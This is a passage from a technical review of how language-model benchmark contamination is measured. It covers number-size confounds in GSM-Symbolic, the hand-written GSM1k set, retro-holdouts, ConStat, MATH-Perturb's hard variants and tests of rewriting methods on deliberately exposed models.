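Nineteen of 20 models moved in the same direction, but all of them answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to have easier numbers than the variants, all the models would tend to score lower on the variants, whether or not they had seen GSM8K.

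### Larger numbers in the variants

The originals do have smaller numbers. Długosz and colleagues extracted every whole number written in digits from both sets of questions and found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12. This means that, at the cut-off where the two sets differ most, the shares of numbers below it differ by 12 percentage points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the ranges close to the original values, but widened them somewhat to get enough instances from each template. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the toy template's ranges exclude even the original question, because the question's total of 62 is below the minimum of 100 and its answer of 14 is below the minimum of 85.

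To estimate the effect, they measured how accurately two models add numbers of different lengths. They predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. This is one template, so the close match for Phi-3.5-mini could be a coincidence, but it shows that the numbers alone can affect accuracy.

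Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic errors were unlikely to explain the larger drops on the longer problems. They extracted the calculations from answers by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This difference of 0.6 points per calculation compounds in problems with several steps. With four calculations and independent errors, the chance of getting them all right would fall by 2.3 points, from 95.7% to 93.4%.

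Długosz and colleagues measured number size as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, and added this measure to their equation. For the toy problem, the sum is 5.1 with the original numbers and 7.4 with Valeria's. After this adjustment, four of the eight significant drops were no longer significant.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that number size explains those four drops. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved considerably closer to 1, from 0.33 to 0.59, but Gemma 2B's only moved from 0.42 to 0.49. The measure is also crude because it leaves out fractions, decimals and the kind of calculation required.

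For a more direct check, Długosz and colleagues had the models write a short Python function for each problem, then ran the code to get the answer, so the models did no arithmetic themselves. Phi-2 scored 60.0% on the originals and 39.7% on the variants when it did the calculations itself, but 63.0% and 66.6% when it wrote code. Its 20-point drop, the only one that survives correction for multiple tests, therefore seems to come mostly from arithmetic.

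Contamination could still have played a part alongside weak arithmetic. A model that is bad at arithmetic but remembers the answers would make few mistakes on the original questions and many on the variants. Writing code would prevent the arithmetic mistakes on both sets, which would hide the effect of memorization.

Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B are better candidates for contamination. Adjusting for number size barely changed their odds ratios, and Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for their performance drops except patterns learned from training data. But both drops became insignificant when the solved examples in the prompt were worded differently, so they could also reflect sensitivity to format. The models may also have learned the patterns from GSM8K's 7,473 official training questions, which are in the same style and which developers are free to use, rather than from leaked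 test items.

### Irrelevant statements that may be relevant

Ambiguous questions might explain the drops on GSM-NoOp, though noise can't. For example, someone who asks how many kiwis Oliver has and mentions that five were small may want the small ones left out.

A small replication from March 2026, published only as a forum post, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The GSM-NoOp questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting statement for each of 1,000 ordinary variants, and 945 of the results were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the statements (12%) to be irrelevant to the answer.

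One of these statements, in a question about a later total, was that a worker had taken three unpaid days off in February. A statement that failed was that officials later ruled that three of a basketball player's shots were worth two points instead of three, which plausibly changes his score.

Across all 945 questions, the models' scores dropped about as much as models' scores had in 2024. On the 117 questions that passed, the drops were between 0 and 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

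This is suggestive but far from conclusive. The re-evaluation used its own distracting statements, which may differ from Apple's. A second auditor, Claude Opus, passed 36% and agreed poorly with GPT-5.5, although the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor. With 117 questions, a real drop of a few points could also go undetected. Finally, a language model may call a statement ambiguous because language models tend to be misled by it, in which case the audit would remove the hardest questions along with the unfair ones.

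Still, GSM-NoOp is poor evidence of contamination. If many of the added statements change what a reasonable reader would answer, the drop in accuracy comes mostly from the changed questions rather than from exposure to GSM8K.

### Training on one instance and testing on another

All of these studies compare scores on originals and variants without knowing what the models had seen in training. Researchers would have to train a model on some instances of a template and test it on others to measure how much of the advantage carries over.

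Mirzadeh and colleagues came fairly close to measuring the effect of having seen a template. They trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, which slightly improved its score on other problems of that kind and lowered its score on problems with two extra clauses. But the training problems came from 50 templates that were not in the test, so the result shows only the effect of practice.

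The published GSM-Symbolic templates would make the missing experiment fairly easy. A researcher could choose 50 templates at random, train a model on 25 instances of each, and test it on the other 25 instances of each and on the 50 templates left out. The gain on the seen templates minus the gain on the unseen ones would measure the advantage of having seen a template with other numbers.

The nearest existing result is in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), which trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch. Their training data included different numbers of copies of the test problems from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. This exposure raised scores on the original problems, but when either the wording or the numbers changed, scores fell to the level of models that had never seen the test, regardless of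 the number of copies in the training data.

This is the direction that matters for audits. The result suggests that new numbers, or even new wording, remove the whole advantage, but larger models could gain much more from the same leak. The largest of these models is about 20 times smaller than the Llama 2 7B model that learned to answer original GSM8K questions from paraphrases. Models this small probably memorised the text and little else. Competition problems are also so hard for them that they may be unable to carry out a method even if they have learned it.

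Developers already find test items with changed numbers in their training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from Nvidia, describes a well-known puzzle about travelling a short distance that appeared in other languages with 50 metres in place of 500. The developers removed such prompts as contamination. They also found other test problems that had been translated into Chinese and changed to ask for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

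A filter can look for shared templates by ignoring the numbers. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics in Bangla, replaced every number and variable with a placeholder and flagged any pair of problems whose texts were at least 90% similar. Among 435 possible test problems and 1,030 training problems, it flagged one pair, which was a false alarm. The two texts looked nearly the same with the numbers hidden, but one problem asked for a lowest common multiple and the other for a greatest common divisor, which need different methods.

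### What a drop, or no drop, says about contamination

A drop in score on template instances suggests contamination if it is too large to be due to chance and remains when the new numbers are as hard as the originals. None of the 20 models in the rerun clearly meets both conditions. A stronger design would draw the new numbers from the same range of sizes as the originals and use far more than 100 templates, since adding instances does not reduce the uncertainty in the original score. Even with this design, the drop would not show the full effect of contamination.

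The absence of a drop is even weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated. GPT-4o's scores of 95.0% and 94.9% would fit a model that never saw GSM8K, but also one that learned the methods from it and applied them equally well to new numbers. The GSM-Symbolic templates and instances are also public, so they may be in the training data of models released since 2024.

Researchers nonetheless use this kind of evidence to argue that a benchmark is uncontaminated. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark based on olympiad problems, reports that models scored about the same on its questions as on versions reworded by GPT-4o, and treats this as a sign of minimal contamination. One of the 12 models tested, o1-mini, dropped 4.0 points, but the drop was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The result suggests that the models had not memorised the questions' wording. But Dekoninck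 and colleagues' comparison with paraphrases failed to detect contamination in a model whose score was inflated by 50 points, because that model had trained on paraphrases.

New numbers would be a tougher test, but detecting a memorized method as well requires a comparison with questions that were not made from the originals, such as those in GSM1k, a set of newly written grade-school problems.

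## Problems written by hand for comparison: GSM1k and MATH-Perturb

GSM1k is a set of 1,205 grade-school word problems that people wrote from scratch to resemble GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues built it at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and tested 63 language models on both sets (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share would earn him $24 in total (the answer is $44).

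A model that memorised GSM8K has no stored answer or method for Lee's problem, so its exposure advantage on GSM1k should be close to zero. If the two sets are equally difficult, the gap between its scores on them is roughly the whole advantage from the leak.

### Matching the difficulty of GSM8K

GSM1k's annotators saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new problem that needed the same number. The instructions told them not to use chatbots or paraphrase the examples. The mix of step counts followed GSM8K's, but a program had estimated GSM8K's counts from the published solutions, and Zhang and colleagues call these estimates rough.

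Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. This step and a quality audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The remaining problems had slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the team removed another 170 to match the answer sizes. GSM-Symbolic had no such step, and its larger numbers may explain part of the drop in scores on it.

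To check how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K, 19 people who had not written any of the problems tried to pick out the GSM1k problem in groups of five, where the other four came from GSM8K. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a result at least this high about 6% of the time, so the sets look very similar but perhaps not identical.

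Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests the new problems are slightly easier, if anything. But with so few people solving about four problems each, the check could miss a difference of several percentage points.

The most direct way to check whether GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard would be to test models that had never seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found little difference between the two sets. But the largest version of GPT-2 solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, and scores that low can't show which set is harder.

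### Which models dropped

Of the 63 models, 52 scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The paper's revised version reports a largest drop of 8.0 points; an earlier version reported drops of up to 13 points. The table shows a selection of the results. Its last column comes from a second run, which used eight solved examples from outside GSM8K in the prompt instead of five from GSM8K's training set.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
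|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B (chat) | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (chat) | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

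Zhang and colleagues put more weight on model families than on single models, and point out that Microsoft's Phi models and most Mistral models dropped at almost every size. Focusing on families is sensible because the results for single models are fragile. The paper describes its significance test as two-tailed, but its results table gives one-tailed p-values, which are half as large. With two-tailed values and the Holm–Bonferroni correction for 63 tests, only the drops of Yi-6B, Math-Shepherd and the chat version of Llama 3 8B remain clearly significant.

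The gap between GSM1k and GSM8K scores also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek's 7B maths model scored 3.1 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the standard prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the other prompt. Switching from the standard prompt to the other raised its GSM8K score from 18.7% to 76.0%, probably because the scoring program marks a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected format.

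The strongest models of 2024 scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large is the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A model that would solve 93% of GSM8K without exposure can also gain at most 7 points from a leak, so the lack of a drop is weak evidence about what was in its training data.

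### Does the drop go with memorised text?

If leaked questions caused the drops, the models that dropped most should also find the text of GSM8K most familiar. Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity with the average log-likelihood per character,

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$th token of a test item, $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that token after reading the ones before it, and $c$ is the number of characters in the item. A value closer to zero means that the model would be more likely to produce the item word for word.

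The rank correlation between this measure and the size of the drop was 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but the analysis gives it as the correlation. If the analysis is right, familiarity accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking.

Several models don't fit the pattern. The base version of Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest likelihood and its chat version the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Llemma, a maths model with public training data, gave GSM8K a high likelihood, but its score barely dropped, even though its developers had found a few GSM8K items in that data. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7.2 points with a fairly low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model that graded Math-Shepherd's reasoning steps during training passed on information about GSM8K's solutions.

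"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" concludes that leaked text is probably only part of the explanation for inflated GSM8k scores. A developer can also inflate scores by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it. An n-gram filter would find nothing in either case, but testing on new problems can still show the inflation.

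### New items compared with new numbers

A memorised method still works when only the numbers change, so new items should produce a larger drop than template instances. The table compares the drops on GSM1k under the standard prompt to those on GSM-Symbolic in Długosz and colleagues' rerun.

| Model | Drop with new numbers | Drop with new items |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 6.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (chat) | 8.5 | 2.5 |
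| Gemma 7B (chat) | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (chat) | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3 | 4.3 |

For six of the seven models, the drop was larger with new numbers. Harder arithmetic in GSM-Symbolic can explain this, whereas exposure to GSM8K can't easily do so. Phi-2's 20-point drop on GSM-Symbolic disappeared when the model wrote code instead of doing the arithmetic itself. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because most of these models are in the table because their drop in the rerun was significant, and with only 100 original problems a significant drop is often partly luck. The prompts also differed. Still, a variant that is easy to make but poorly matched in difficulty can make contamination look greater than a new problem would, even though it is worse at detecting contamination.

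Zhang and colleagues add that new items are preferable because a template produces only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. They kept GSM1k private at first but promised to release it by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it.

### A stricter test of whether two sets match

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) asked for stronger evidence that a new set is equivalent to the old one. They call such a set a retro-holdout, meaning that it was written after the benchmark's release but could pass for a portion its makers had held back.

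They built a retro-holdout for TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The writers used no language models and based each new entry on one drawn at random from the original. This makes a retro-holdout closer to the original than a set written purely from a specification.

They covered only the "misconceptions" questions that TruthfulQA's makers had not filtered by difficulty. For another part of the benchmark, the makers kept only questions that a version of GPT-3 got wrong. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection.

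A retro-holdout has to pass four tests at the 5% level:

- Models from before the benchmark's release score about the same on both sets.
- BERT, a small language model, can't learn to tell which set an entry comes from.
- The entries' embeddings (the vectors that represent their meanings) show no systematic difference between the sets.
- People can't pick out the new entry from a group of three.

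The new set passed all four tests. BERT was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people were right 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The older models' scores on the two sets differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points.

Passing means only that the tests found no difference. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference was 7 to 8 points, so the sets could still differ noticeably in difficulty. As with GSM1k, older models also tend to be weak. Haimes and colleagues tried to improve their performance by giving them solved examples and allowing several answers.

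Tests of 20 newer models on the retro-holdout showed inflation of up to 16 points. Inflation was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Unlike GSM1k, the retro-holdout showed a substantial gap for OpenAI's leading model, though on a different benchmark where scores were further from the maximum.

Haimes and colleagues also ran their tests on GSM1k and concluded that it is too easy to tell apart from GSM8K. This is a reason for caution, but a program may be able to distinguish two equally difficult sets by the names and topics in their problems. Only comparing older models' scores on the two sets measures the difference in difficulty directly.

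### How the reference set limits what a comparison can find

ConStat is the method from the first section in which Dekoninck and colleagues use a panel of reference models to correct for differences in difficulty. It finds a model's percentile within the panel on the reference set and predicts the score at the same percentile on the original benchmark. In symbols, the estimated inflation is

$$\hat\delta = s_O - F_O^{-1}\big(F_R(s_R)\big),$$

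where $s_O$ and $s_R$ are the model's scores on the original benchmark and the reference set, and $F_O$ and $F_R$ convert a score on each into a percentile. In practice, they fit a smooth curve through the panel's scores and include an imaginary model that guesses at random. To calculate a p-value, they repeatedly resample both the questions and the panel.

Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish three levels of contamination according to the reference set that reveals it.

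| Reference set | Level | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the benchmark | Syntax-specific | Any advantage that survives rewording |
| Newly generated questions of the same kind | Sample-specific | Inflation that extends to all questions in the benchmark's style |
| A different benchmark for the same skill | Benchmark-specific | Inflation that extends to both benchmarks |

A paraphrase comparison detects only the narrowest kind of contamination, because any advantage that is equal on originals and paraphrases cancels out. The models that Dekoninck and colleagues trained on half of GSM8K show how much the comparison misses. In the table, "light" training means one epoch with other data mixed in, and all figures are in percentage points.

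| Model and training | True inflation | Estimate from paraphrases | Estimate from generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, originals, five epochs | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, originals, light | 50.7 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, paraphrases, light | 20.7 | −4.5 | 25.7 |
| Phi-2, originals, five epochs | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2, originals, light | 12.1 | 4.3 | 16.5 |
| Phi-2, paraphrases, light | 6.3 | −2.7 | 6.9 |

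The rows for models trained on the originals show what happens in a repeated audit, when the owner has the old items and the auditor returns with paraphrases. Five epochs of training on the originals raised Llama 2's score on them by 79.4 points. The gap between originals and paraphrases accounts for 40.4 of those points, so about 39 carried over to paraphrases the model had never seen. Across the four rows, between 36% and 64% of the gain carried over. These shares are approximate because the paraphrase column is an estimate that depends on the reference models.

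Estimates from generated questions were much closer to the true inflation, though too high in all six cases. A language model wrote these questions, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn that such questions may contain more errors and be easier for the model that wrote them.

None of the ordinary reference models showed syntax-specific contamination on any of the four benchmarks. Using generated questions, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that Mistral 7B's GSM8K score was inflated by 8.3 points, but the model dropped only 2.7 points on GSM1k. They found no significant inflation for Phi-2, which dropped clearly on GSM1k. Both methods indicate that some models of this period had inflated GSM8K scores, but they differ on which ones.

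Using a different benchmark as the reference brings further problems, because the two tests can differ in format. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that Phi-2's GSM8K score was 36.4 points too high when they used MathQA as the reference set, but they doubt that contamination explains the whole gap. GSM8K lets a model write out its working, whereas their MathQA test required an immediate choice between options, which particularly disadvantages a small model trained to reason in steps.

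The top three 7B models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, are a more convincing case, with GSM8K scores 7 to 8 points above those predicted from generated questions. With thousands of models on the leaderboard, some would reach the top partly through luck or tuning to its benchmarks, even if no test item had entered their training data.

### Small edits that defeat the old method

GSM1k avoids the original items altogether, whereas *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) modifies them. It took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, the competition mathematics benchmark, and had 12 doctoral students edit each one in two ways. A simple change, usually to the numbers, leaves the method intact. A hard change also alters little of the text, but it produces a structural variant, which the original method no longer solves. Both kinds of change give a new answer.

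In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that those three were sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 groups of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12. A simple change, invented here as an example, would be to seat 12 people instead. The same method would then give 12/220, or 3/55.

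In the published hard change, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the solver has to find the probability that the second presenter sat next to both the first and the third. The three must still be sitting together, but now with the second presenter in the middle. Only two of the six possible orders work, so the answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from December 2024, without letting them run code.

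| Model | Originals | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Every model did worse on the problems with hard changes than on the originals. The abstract reports drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but these compare the hard changes with the simple ones. The drops from the originals were 15.8 points for o1-mini and 14.3 for Gemini.

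### Remembering the method when it no longer works

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12 to the problem about presenters. It reasoned that the three people must be sitting together, then continued as if that were the whole question. It was right in ten of 20 attempts, and three of its ten mistakes were of this kind.

Another original problem asks for all integers $n$ that satisfy $\lfloor n^2/4 \rfloor - \lfloor n/2 \rfloor^2 = 2$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The hard change makes the equation $\lfloor n^2/9 \rfloor - \lfloor n/3 \rfloor^2 = 2$ and asks only for the smallest solution, which is 10. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found the two solutions, 10 and 13, but gave both, as the original question asked, although that question wasn't in the prompt.

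Huang and colleagues call this a new form of memorisation, in which a model applies a technique it has learned without checking that it still fits. People do this too, as a later section describes. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by each model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorisation. If those errors are typical, it explains up to about 8 of the 15.8 points o1-mini lost. But with only 20 errors inspected, o1-mini's true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

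Some of these errors might have happened without any exposure. A person who had never seen the original could also read the condition about presenters too quickly and conclude that the three only had to sit together. Repeating the original problem's answer is a less ambiguous sign of exposure, but this happened in only 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard changes and 14 of GPT-4o's 169.

### Exposure or added difficulty

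For the hard changes, annotators were instructed to write problems that required deeper understanding and harder problem-solving skills. Typical edits raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the greater difficulty, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), a later study of how changed numbers affect models, also describes the hard changes as adding complexity. Without scores from an unexposed model, the effects of difficulty and exposure can't be separated using the size of the drop alone.

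Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from MATH's official training set, which developers are free to train on, and 115 come from its test set. If the two groups are equally difficult, a model's extra accuracy on the training-set problems estimates what it gained from training on them. Huang and colleagues report accuracy for each group, and the table shows the difference in percentage points for the five models where it was largest on the originals.

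| Model | Originals | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 27.1 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 20.8 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| NuminaMath 7B | 18.2 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Mathstral 7B | 16.3 | 14.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 13.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

The training-set problems don't seem to be easier in general, because o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse on them than on the test-set problems. On the simple changes, four of the five models kept between 38% and 87% of their extra accuracy. This suggests that knowing the original problem often helps a model solve it with new numbers, although the experiment with much smaller models in the previous section found no such benefit. On the hard changes, little of the advantage remained.

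Each figure has a standard error of roughly 4 to 6 points, so the pattern across the models is more reliable than any single row. The models solved few of the hard problems, which limited how large an advantage could appear. If the test-set problems had also leaked, the differences would understate the effect of exposure.

The same split suggests that added difficulty causes much of the drop for the strongest models. If training on the originals were the main cause, o1-mini should have dropped more on changed versions of training-set problems than on changed versions of test-set problems. It dropped 14.6 points on the training-set versions and 17.4 on the test-set versions. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, dropping 31.1 and 22.6 points. This comparison can't rule out that a habit learned from many similar problems contributed to the drop, because such a habit would affect both groups.

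### Putting the original in the prompt

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, then asked the models to solve the changed version. As a control, they used a random solved problem from the same branch of mathematics.

| Model | Simple: no example / random / original | Hard: no example / random / original |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 95.0 / 92.8 / 95.0 | 78.5 / 76.0 / 78.5 |
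| GPT-4o | 62.0 / 63.1 / 77.1 | 39.4 / 37.3 / 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 / 62.4 / 83.2 | 38.7 / 40.9 / 49.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9 / 45.5 / 68.1 | 26.5 / 23.7 / 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 31.5 / 28.3 / 36.6 | 10.0 / 6.5 / 10.8 |

Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the original solution raised its score by almost 25 points on the simple changes and 11 on the hard ones. A method that no longer solves a problem can still contain useful steps. For example, the 1/12 from the original is a step towards the 1/36.

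Including the original problem in the prompt can also mislead a model. GPT-4o solved 41 hard problems that it had failed without the original, but failed 31 that it had solved. For o1-mini, 24 problems changed in each direction, so its score stayed the same. Huang and colleagues attribute the new failures to the misleading example. Some are probably due to chance, since these models often give different answers to the same problem on repeated attempts. A second run without the example would have shown how many.

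A solution in the prompt is a stronger form of exposure than one in the training data, because the model can use it directly while solving the problem. Even so, the hard changes removed most of the benefit that remained after the simple changes, and most of the 18 models gained under 5 points on the problems with hard changes.

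## Twenty rewriting methods tested on models that had seen the originals

Huang and colleagues gave models the original problem in the prompt, whereas Sun and colleagues trained ten models on the original questions from five benchmarks, then tested them on versions rewritten with twenty methods. This is the most direct test so far of whether rewriting removes the advantage a model gains from having seen the questions. Sun and colleagues conclude that methods that keep a question's meaning don't reliably remove this advantage, while methods that change the meaning produce a noticeably different test.

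The measure of success also counts changes unrelated to the leak, so the results are much more informative for some benchmarks than for others.

### What Clean-Eval and Inference-Time Decontamination had claimed

Two of the twenty methods are claimed to bring an exposed model's score close to its true level. In *CLEAN–EVAL*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2024) used a version of GPT-3 to paraphrase test items and to translate them into other languages and back. They used the same model to filter out rewrites whose meaning had changed, then kept the remaining rewrite that least resembled the original.

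*Inference-Time Decontamination* (ITD; Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) rewrote only the items that a detector flagged as probably leaked. GPT-4 gave GSM8K problems a new story with the same numbers (sweets instead of eggs, for example) and replaced words in MMLU questions and options with synonyms. ITD repeats this up to three times, stopping once the detector no longer flags the item.

Both groups trained a version of Llama 2 7B on test items. For a baseline without exposure, the Clean-Eval experiment used a second copy of the model, trained on a different part of each dataset. The ITD experiment used the half of the test items left out of training. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the exposed score and the baseline remained after rewriting. The ITD rows come from a run that rewrote every item, whether or not it had been flagged.

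| Method and benchmark | Exposed, originals | Exposed, rewritten | Baseline | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-Eval, GSM8K | 50.7 | 26.3 | 7.0 | 44% |
| Clean-Eval, BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 99.3 | 91.3 | 73.3 | 69% |
| Clean-Eval, C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 30.0 | 96% |
| Clean-Eval, MMLU | 82.7 | 25.0 | 37.3 | none |
| ITD, GSM8K | 40.1 | 28.8 | 18.6 | 47% |
| ITD, MMLU | 87.5 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 23% |

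If the rewritten items were as hard as the originals, close to half of the advantage on GSM8K remained under each method. This agrees with Dekoninck and colleagues' experiment, in which 36% to 64% carried over to paraphrases. ITD's advertised reductions of 22.9% on GSM8K and 19.0% on MMLU are percentages of the whole exposed score, not of the advantage. They come from the run that rewrote only flagged items, which left 57% of the advantage on GSM8K and 51% on MMLU.

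Clean-Eval's score of 25% on MMLU is also a failure. It is 12 points below the baseline and no better than guessing among four options, so something other than the leak must have lowered it, perhaps damage to the questions.

Rewrites that change an item's meaning can lower scores and so look like successful decontamination. On SST2, which asks whether a snippet of a film review is positive or negative, GPT-3 scored 78.0% on Clean-Eval's rewrites. Without the step that rejects changes in meaning, it scored 56.3%, not much better than chance. However, when Clean-Eval rejects an item's rewrites, it keeps the original wording, so the leak still has its full effect on that item.

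### Exposing ten models on purpose

Sun and colleagues started with 14 open models and looked for signs that any had already seen the benchmarks. They used three checks:

- Does the model give unusually high probabilities even to the least predictable words of the test items?
- Does it find the items more probable in their published order than in a shuffled order?
- Can it guess the text of a wrong answer option that has been hidden from it?

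Four models failed at least one check on at least one benchmark. The remaining ten had between 3 and 34 billion parameters.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model was uncontaminated. Phi-3-medium passed the order check on MMLU with a p-value of 0.050, exactly at the cut-off, and in one of Zhang and colleagues' two runs it scored 4.4 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. If some models had already seen a benchmark, the experiment would underestimate how much a leak helps.

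The benchmarks were GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA, a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, and RepliQA, whose questions are about invented people and places. RepliQA came out in December 2024, too late for any of the ten models to have trained on it.

Sun and colleagues then trained each model on each benchmark in two ways. For mild exposure, they mixed three copies of each test item with 20,000 unrelated instructions and answers and trained for one epoch. For intensive exposure, they trained for three epochs on the test items alone. Despite the names, the models saw each item three times in both cases, and only the amount of other text differed.

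The training affected the models very unevenly. After mild exposure, Falcon3 10B gained 0.8 points on RepliQA, while Yi-1.5 34B gained 83.1.

### Fidelity and resistance

Sun and colleagues judge a rewriting method by comparing lists of right and wrong answers. Let $R(M, D)$ be the list for model $M$ on benchmark $D$, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. $D^S$ is the benchmark after rewriting by method $S$, and $M^D$ is the model after training on the original benchmark. For two lists $a$ and $b$ covering the same $n$ questions, the share on which they differ is

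$$H(a,b) = \frac{\#\{i : a_i \neq b_i\}}{n},$$

where # means "the number of".

The two scores are then

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - H\big(R(M,D),\, R(M,D^S)\big),$$

$$\text{Resistance} = 1 - H\big(R(M,D^S),\, R(M^D,D^S)\big).$$

Fidelity is the share of questions for which a model that hasn't seen the benchmark gets both the original and its variant right, or both wrong. Resistance is the share of variants for which a model's result, right or wrong, stays the same after it is trained on the originals. A method that leaves the benchmark unchanged has a fidelity of 1 but usually poor resistance.

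The following invented results for five questions show how the scores work.

| Model and test | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed, originals | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Unexposed, variants | right | wrong | right | right | right | 80% |
| Exposed, variants | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 40% |

The first two rows agree only on question 1, so fidelity is 1/5. The last two rows agree on questions 2, 4 and 5, so resistance is 3/5.

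The exposed model's accuracy on the variants equals the unexposed model's accuracy on the originals, but only because the variants were much easier and exposure made the model worse at them, and these two effects happened to cancel. The model solved questions 1 and 2 in one case and questions 4 and 5 in the other. Some earlier studies would have called this rewriting a complete success because the two accuracies match.

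### Scores for the twenty methods

GPT-4o carried out all of the rewriting. Eleven of the methods make a single kind of edit:

- to the question alone: synonyms, a different sentence structure, typing errors, an irrelevant web address in front, or an introductory scene
- to the answer options alone: new wording, a new order, or extra wrong options
- to both: translation into Chinese, translation into French, or translation into Chinese and back.

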